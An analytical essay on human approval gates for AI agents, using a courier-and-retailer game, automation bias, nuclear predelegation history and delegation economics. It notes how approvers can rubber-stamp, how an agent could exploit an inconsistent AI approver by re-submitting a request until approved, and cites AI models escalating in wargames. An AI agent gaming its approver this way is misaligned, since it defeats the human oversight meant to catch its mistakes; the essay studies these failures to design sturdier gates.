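Falcone and colleagues explain why automation bias is likely in early warning. Missile attacks almost never happen, so a system that reports "no attack" is right nearly every day. Its operators may conclude that it is very accurate, although it has hardly ever had to detect an attack. Falcone and colleagues also expect operators to overestimate a system's accuracy more when they can't see the original data. An agent's record on refunds is similarly weak evidence of whether it can tell a hostile surge from a fault.

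The missile-defence crew in Iraq trusted their system and Petrov distrusted his, but the systems' defaults may also help explain why the two cases ended differently. The Iraq system fired unless somebody stopped it, whereas Petrov's warning went no further unless he passed it on. An approval requirement shares the safer default of Petrov's system, but a tired approver can still let a mistake through with one click.

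In the game, suppose the manager reads half of the requests carefully, with the same results as before, and approves the rest unread. She then approves 80% of the requests against offenders and 55% of those against innocent retailers. The credibility of the threat rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but f rises from 0.02 to 0.11. If she approves everything, p = 1 and f = 0.2, the same as with no gate, except that the agent acts later.

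So in this example, an inattentive approver leaves deterrence intact but fails to protect the innocent, which was the reason for having her. A firm therefore can't judge its approval requirement by whether customers behave. It has to look at how often she refuses requests that later turn out to be mistaken, and it could test this by occasionally sending her a request it knows to be wrong.

It is uncertain how common the problem is at real approval gates for AI agents. Rivera and colleagues, Johnson, and Falcone and colleagues give good reasons to expect it, but none measured how often approvers approve an agent's mistaken requests. The obvious precautions take little effort in any case. The courier can keep routine refunds out of the manager's queue and include the raw query counts with each request instead of only the agent's conclusion.

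Replacing her with a second AI system would solve fatigue but might introduce inconsistency. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in nuclear-policy scenarios, and put every question to each model five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models were advising a state in single questions, not reviewing another agent's requests, but an approver that gives inconsistent answers is easy to exploit. If it approves a bad request 20% of the time and the agent can ask five times, the agent's chance of approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The courier should allow one decision per incident unless new evidence appears.

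### One gate or two

To prevent mistakes, a party often benefits from adopting a gate even if its opponent does not agree to have one too. The careful manager saves the courier an average of 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 per innocent retailer, whether or not the retailer's agent also needs approval. In the figures on retaliation chains, one gate also removes most of the danger.

Experts reached a similar conclusion in a wargame run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense, they judged that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols to keep their drones and unmanned vessels from colliding with Chinese ones, even if China refused, or agreed and then cheated. This was expert opinion, not a measured effect, but the logic is sound for collisions because a drone that avoids hitting another by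 accident gives up little of its side's ability to deter.

One-sided restraint is riskier when the opponent is looking for a chance to exploit it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was consistently cautious and lost all four games against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. When it played a copy of itself, the game ran for the full forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, though one copy slowly lost territory throughout. There was only one such game, and GPT-5.2's restraint came from the model itself, not from an approver.

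Human opponents may also push harder if they know that a person is involved. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), 1,395 people played a contest in which each side could continue or concede. They escalated more against an opponent described as human than against one described as an optimising machine. Participants who were told for certain that they faced a human did face one, so part of the difference could reflect how the opponents played. The human in the experiment was the competitor, and a person who only approves an AI agent's actions may not have the same effect.

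With mutual gates, each side needs a way to check that the other has kept its word. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two nations that sign an arms control agreement while each uses its own AI model to help it make decisions. It points out that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will choose catastrophic escalation. An approval rule might be easier to inspect than a model because it leaves records of who approved what, but a government could keep those records and still tell its approvers to agree to everything.

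What the second gate covers also matters. If the courier's manager approves only 30% of justified requests, the retailer will overuse the service, and making the retailer's agent ask before it *retaliates* won't change that. To help, the gate would have to make the agent ask before it exceeds its query limit. This wouldn't stop a retailer whose managers want the extra capacity, but they would at least have to choose to take it. It would stop an agent that had found the courier's weakness by trial and error, as well as some of the faults that make innocent retailers look guilty.

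## What the opponent knows about the gate

A gate on the courier's agent changes the retailer's behaviour only if it changes what the retailer expects. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the retailer knows the agent must ask for approval, and roughly how often the manager agrees. The retailer may know much less, since the courier could keep the gate secret, announce a gate that outsiders can't check, or announce the gate without saying which actions need approval.

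The reluctant manager approves 30% of requests against deliberate offenders and 10% of those against retailers with a software fault. One retailer in five has such a fault, and an agent without a gate disconnects them all. The last column of the table covers the retailer in a contract dispute with the courier. This retailer estimates a 20% chance of deliberate disconnection, adds the chance of a mistaken one, and pre-emptively moves to another courier if the total is above one in three.

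| What the retailer knows | p | f | Credibility needed | Does it hold back from overuse? | Risk it sees after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gate | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.412 | No | 22%, so it stays |
| Nothing, because the gate is secret | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | Yes | 36%, so it leaves |
| The courier claims to have a gate, which is as likely false as true | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.466 | Yes | 29%, so it stays |
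| There is a gate, but a 20% chance that disconnection lies below its threshold | 0.44 | 0.056 | 0.434 | Yes | 24%, so it stays |

A secret gate leaves deterrence intact, because the retailer expects the same response as from an agent that never asks for approval. The manager also spares 180 of every 200 innocent retailers with a fault. But a secret gate can't reassure a retailer that fears a mistake, because the retailer doesn't know that anyone is checking.

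The secret is also hard to keep. Each of those 180 retailers sent three times its limit and stayed connected, so each now has good reason to think the agent doesn't disconnect customers automatically. Once they tell each other what happened, the first row of the table applies to them, and they can start overusing the service.

In the last two rows, the courier seems to get everything it wants, because the retailer neither cheats nor leaves. With these payoffs, that happens as long as the retailer sees a chance of between about 19% and 81% that the agent can disconnect it without asking. With other payoffs, there may be no such range. If leaving reduced the retailer's payoff by 1.4 instead of 2, the retailer would stay only if it put that chance below 12%, but would be deterred from cheating only if it put the chance above 19%.

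### Secret instructions in economic theory

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract with a delegate can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if the opponent never sees the contract. The argument assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and that the principal and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. An opponent can't react to terms it doesn't see, so the principal gains nothing by committing the delegate to respond badly to what the opponent actually does.

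Katz added that these conditions typically fail. Terms that a firm writes only to motivate a delegate or share risk may then also commit the delegate. Debtors know that collectors usually work for a share of what they recover, so they believe a collector's threats without reading his contract. An AI agent needs no such motivation. The retailer's best clue to whether a courier has a gate is what firms normally do. Most published guidance recommends approval for drastic actions, so the retailer may well assume that a courier has a gate if it doesn't say whether it does.

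Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, reached a more favourable result. In their version of the ultimatum game, the proposer can keep 5 and offer 1 (a low offer) or keep 1 and offer 5 (a high offer). The responder can pay to hire a delegate, whose contract is either tough, rewarding her for rejecting a low offer, or weak, rewarding her for accepting any offer. The proposer sees whether he faces a delegate, but not which contract she has. A high offer always earns him 1, while a low offer earns him 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so he makes the high offer if he is at least 80% sure that the contract is tough.

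The proposer has good reason to be sure, because the responder could have accepted a low offer herself for free and would hardly pay somebody to do it for her. Koçkesen and Ok prove a more general version of this by restricting what players may believe after an unexpected move. If a game has a Nash outcome that the principal prefers to the one she would get by playing herself, and in which the opponent acts rationally throughout, she will delegate as long as doing so is cheap enough.

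The two results differ for two reasons. First, the principal in Katz's model must delegate, so the opponent can't learn anything from the fact that she does. Second, Katz compares Nash outcomes, whereas Koçkesen and Ok ask which outcomes survive when players must also act rationally at every later step. The retailer's good behaviour is already a Nash outcome of the running game, so a secret contract only has to make the threat behind it believable.

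This probably helps the courier less than it helps the responder. Firms mostly deploy AI agents to save on wages, so the retailer can't infer from an agent's presence that its instructions are tough. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody changes the contract once the game has begun, but a gate lets the manager change it.

The closest model to a courier that advertises automatic disconnection and quietly adds a gate comes from Caillaud and colleagues (1995), as summarised in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (2008). A principal announces a contract publicly and may then rewrite it in secret. Whether the announcement still has any effect depends on whether aggression by one side makes the other more or less aggressive, and on whether each side's actions help or harm the other. The theory's predictions are even weaker when both sides can give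 their delegates secret contracts. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) covers this case, in which nearly any Nash outcome can occur, provided each side gets more than it could guarantee itself.

### When the opponent assumes the worst

The third row of the table assumes that an unsure retailer averages over the possibilities. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) describes a setting in which the unsure party treats everyone as the least committed type.

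In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower defaults, a court seizes her assets, so a borrower with more assets is less tempted to default. If the investor knows the borrower has assets of at least 0.75, she offers 50% interest, borrows 0.5 and earns 0.25. If he can't see her assets and they might be as low as 0.1, she offers about 9%, borrows about 0.09 and earns 0.08, however rich she is.

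Suppose that every borrower offers 50% and that 80% of them would repay. The wary investor lends only 0.2. A rich borrower could offer slightly under 20%. If this convinced the investor that she would repay, he would lend almost as much as before and she would pay far less interest. A borrower who plans to default gains nothing from a lower rate, because she never pays it, and she loses a little from the smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that anyone offering the lower rate intends to repay. Game theorists call this the Intuitive Criterion. Rich borrowers then abandon the 50% offer, so it can't last. In every arrangement that survives this test, all borrowers offer what the poorest could credibly promise.

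Li concludes that disclosure helps only if it improves the worst case. If this held for the courier, showing that its managers approve 60% of justified requests on average would not help as long as a customer thought it might have drawn a manager who approves only 10%. Proving that every manager approves at least half would be enough to deter the retailer.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to threats. Li's borrowers make promises and can reveal their strength through the terms they offer, whereas the courier in the running game offers no terms. Borrowers must also spend money to keep their promises, but a threat that works never has to be carried out, so a weak courier can make the same threat as a strong one until somebody tests it. Finally, the model covers only a single meeting, and Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion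 about whether hidden commitment power matters.

### Which claims to believe

The courier would like to tell nervous customers about the gate without revealing it to customers who are tempted to break the rules. Its brochure might promise that a person reviews every disconnection, while its letter to the retailer, which can also read the brochure, warns that the system will cut off offenders automatically.

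A claim deserves the most weight when it hurts whoever makes it. The retailer should probably believe the courier if it admits in the middle of a dispute that its manager must approve a disconnection. The retailer learns little if the courier instead announces that it has removed the gate, because a courier that still had one would say the same. The proposers in *Lying about Delegation* had a similar motive when they falsely claimed that somebody else was deciding. The courier can make a promise of restraint more believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it, such as large damages to any customer it disconnects without a named person's approval.

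The courier could also let the retailer's engineers inspect the agent's code to confirm that the command to disconnect a customer fails without an approval. But the engineers couldn't easily confirm that the courier runs this code, that no other program or employee can disconnect a customer, or that the courier won't change the code later. Proving that there is no gate would be even harder, since the courier owns the agent and can presumably switch it off.

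Logs would show the retailer how often and how quickly the manager approved past requests, but the courier could leave things out. They would also reveal which nights she is slow to answer. A neutral auditor could keep that private by reading the logs and publishing only a minimum approval rate. Li recommends something similar for credit ratings, which sort borrowers into bands and let each borrow on the terms that the weakest in its band deserves. The courier could make the gate itself checkable by giving an outside firm one of two passwords needed for any disconnection. That firm would then be a second approver, which would cause delays like those caused by the dual key in Bosnia.

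Even a small error rate can undermine an inspection. Li cites the economist Kyle Bagwell's 1995 result that slight noise in what a follower observes can eliminate the value of a leader's commitment. If the retailer were certain that the courier had removed its gate, it would assume that any inspection finding the gate still in place was mistaken, so the courier could safely keep the gate. A retailer that foresees this can't be certain that the gate is gone.

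An opponent can also test whether the gate exists. Suppose the courier says that its agent disconnects offenders automatically, and the retailer gives this a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the agent disconnects an offender 95% of the time. If it is false, the reluctant manager has to approve each disconnection and does so 30% of the time. The threat's credibility is then about 0.63, which is high enough that the retailer won't risk its own account on a test. Instead, it opens a second account under another name and uses it to send three times the limit. If nothing happens, the retailer should lower the chance that the claim is true to about 7%, and the threat's credibility falls to 0.34, which is too low to deter it.

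Response times can also reveal a gate. An agent that disconnects some offenders within seconds on a Tuesday and others after fourteen hours on a Saturday almost certainly has to wait for someone's approval.

### Eisenhower's secret instructions

In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower did the reverse and secretly removed part of the approval gate on American nuclear weapons, starting with air defence. A panel of scientists warned in 1955 that officers facing a bomber attack would have no time to ask for permission. In April 1956, Eisenhower let officers fire nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in certain emergencies without further approval, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

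He approved broader instructions in late 1959. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that what commanders could do depended on the type of attack:

| Situation | What commanders could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire missiles at the United States | Attack them with nuclear weapons without consulting the president |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States, president out of reach | Strategic Air Command could strike Soviet territory |
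| Soviet attack on American forces abroad only, with the president out of reach or a catastrophic defeat imminent | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |

In the last two cases, commanders first had to make every effort to reach the president, short of putting their forces' survival at risk. Burr (2001) points out that a conventional attack on major American forces abroad could be enough to trigger the authority. The authority lasted only until commanders could reach the president or someone entitled to act for him. Eisenhower tightened several drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

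Eisenhower said that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. The existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s.

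The air-defence authority became public much sooner. In September 1957 Earle Partridge, the general who held it, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". The Pentagon had cleared the article, which attracted little attention until a *New York Times* reporter cited it a year later. The Pentagon then issued a clearer ban on discussing the subject.

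Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, had talked about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled their use, according to a note to McGeorge Bundy's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The claim was false, because that March Johnson had approved essentially the same secret instructions as Eisenhower. Bundy, his national security adviser, urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Four days later, Johnson and Bundy discussed repeating the Seattle statement, according to the catalogue entry for the LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 5692* (1964). Johnson never corrected the record. Outsiders had no way to verify his claim, and the gate he described existed only in part.

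Keeping the instructions secret reduced their deterrent effect. They mattered most if a surprise attack killed the president or cut him off from his commanders. A Soviet planner who believed that only the president could order retaliation might have hoped to prevent it by destroying Washington. The instructions could remove that hope only if he knew or suspected that they existed. The United States therefore accepted the risk that a commander would use nuclear weapons by mistake, without getting the full deterrent benefit.

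The loss was probably small, though. If the Soviet Union stood to gain 1 from a successful attack and lose 100 from retaliation, a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it, and no planner could have been 99% sure that destroying Washington would prevent retaliation. Soviet officials may also have read Partridge's interview or guessed. The released documents are American and don't show what the Soviet leadership believed. Secrecy also helped by avoiding the quarrel with allies that Dulles feared and giving Soviet leaders less reason to worry that one nervous general could start a war.

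The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that in 1998 the White House still refused to say whether arrangements for delegating nuclear strike approval existed, while other sources said that some elements did. An adversary could therefore assume that the president normally decides, without knowing what commanders might do if they couldn't reach him.

### Announcing the gate but hiding the threshold

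The courier could copy this on purpose by announcing that its agent needs approval for some actions and refusing to say which. In the last row of the opening table, a one-in-five chance that the agent can disconnect the retailer without approval is enough to deter overuse, while the retailer still expects a person to catch most mistakes.

The courier could also hide the manager's own standard for approving disconnection, which sets the upper end of the unprotected range. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, show why it should leave the opponent only moderately uncertain. In their model, a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the responder can send a delegate whose costs of agreeing are unknown but on average equal to the responder's own. The proposer can make a generous offer that any such delegate would accept, or a less generous one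 that she would accept only half the time. He makes the generous offer when her costs are moderately uncertain, which benefits the responder, and risks the less generous one when they are very uncertain. The responder therefore chooses moderate uncertainty, and the parties always reach an agreement, though they provide less of the public good than would be best for them jointly.

The retailer faces a similar choice. As before, it loses 3 from throttling and 10 from disconnection, and it nets almost 4 if it knows the manager's standard is 7. Now suppose it knows only that the standard is one of two equally likely values that average 7. It can stay just below the lower value or gamble by going just below the higher one. The figures are its approximate average gains.

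| Manager's standard | Staying below the lower value | Going just below the higher value | Retailer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | 3 | 1.5 | Plays safe |
| 5.25 or 8.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Either |
| 5 or 9 | 2 | 2.5 | Gambles |

Moderate uncertainty cuts the retailer's gain from almost 4 to a little over 2. With more uncertainty, the retailer provokes the courier with a surge worth almost 9 and has an even chance of being disconnected, which both firms would rather avoid. This resembles the misjudgment that Schelling blamed for the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. The courier can't control what the retailer believes. The courier may intend the range to be 6 to 8, but an overconfident retailer might still gamble because it thinks a standard of 8 is almost certain.

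The retailer can soon discover an undisclosed standard that never changes. It could start with a surge worth 3.5 and add 0.5 every weekend. If the standard is 7, the retailer makes a profit on each of the first seven weekends, 14 in all, and loses 3 on the eighth. The search is therefore profitable, at least if the courier eventually restores the connection. To prevent this, the courier could draw a new standard at random every week. The retailer could then learn the range from past surges, but not the current week's value.

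But a changing standard is hard to apply. The manager might have to disconnect one customer for a surge worth 6 after forgiving another for one worth 7.5, and both customers could complain that she was arbitrary. Vagueness also makes it easier for her to do nothing, because nobody can accuse the courier of breaking its word. George H. W. Bush kept the same freedom in 1991, when he warned Saddam Hussein of "a terrible price" for using chemical weapons but didn't say whether the response would be nuclear.

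Honest customers suffer most if they can't tell which behaviour is forbidden. The courier can avoid much of this harm by publishing the query limit, the appeals process and the fact that a person reviews serious penalties. It can keep secret only which penalties the agent can impose without approval. A customer that stays within its limit then has little need to know which penalties those are, except in case of a fault.
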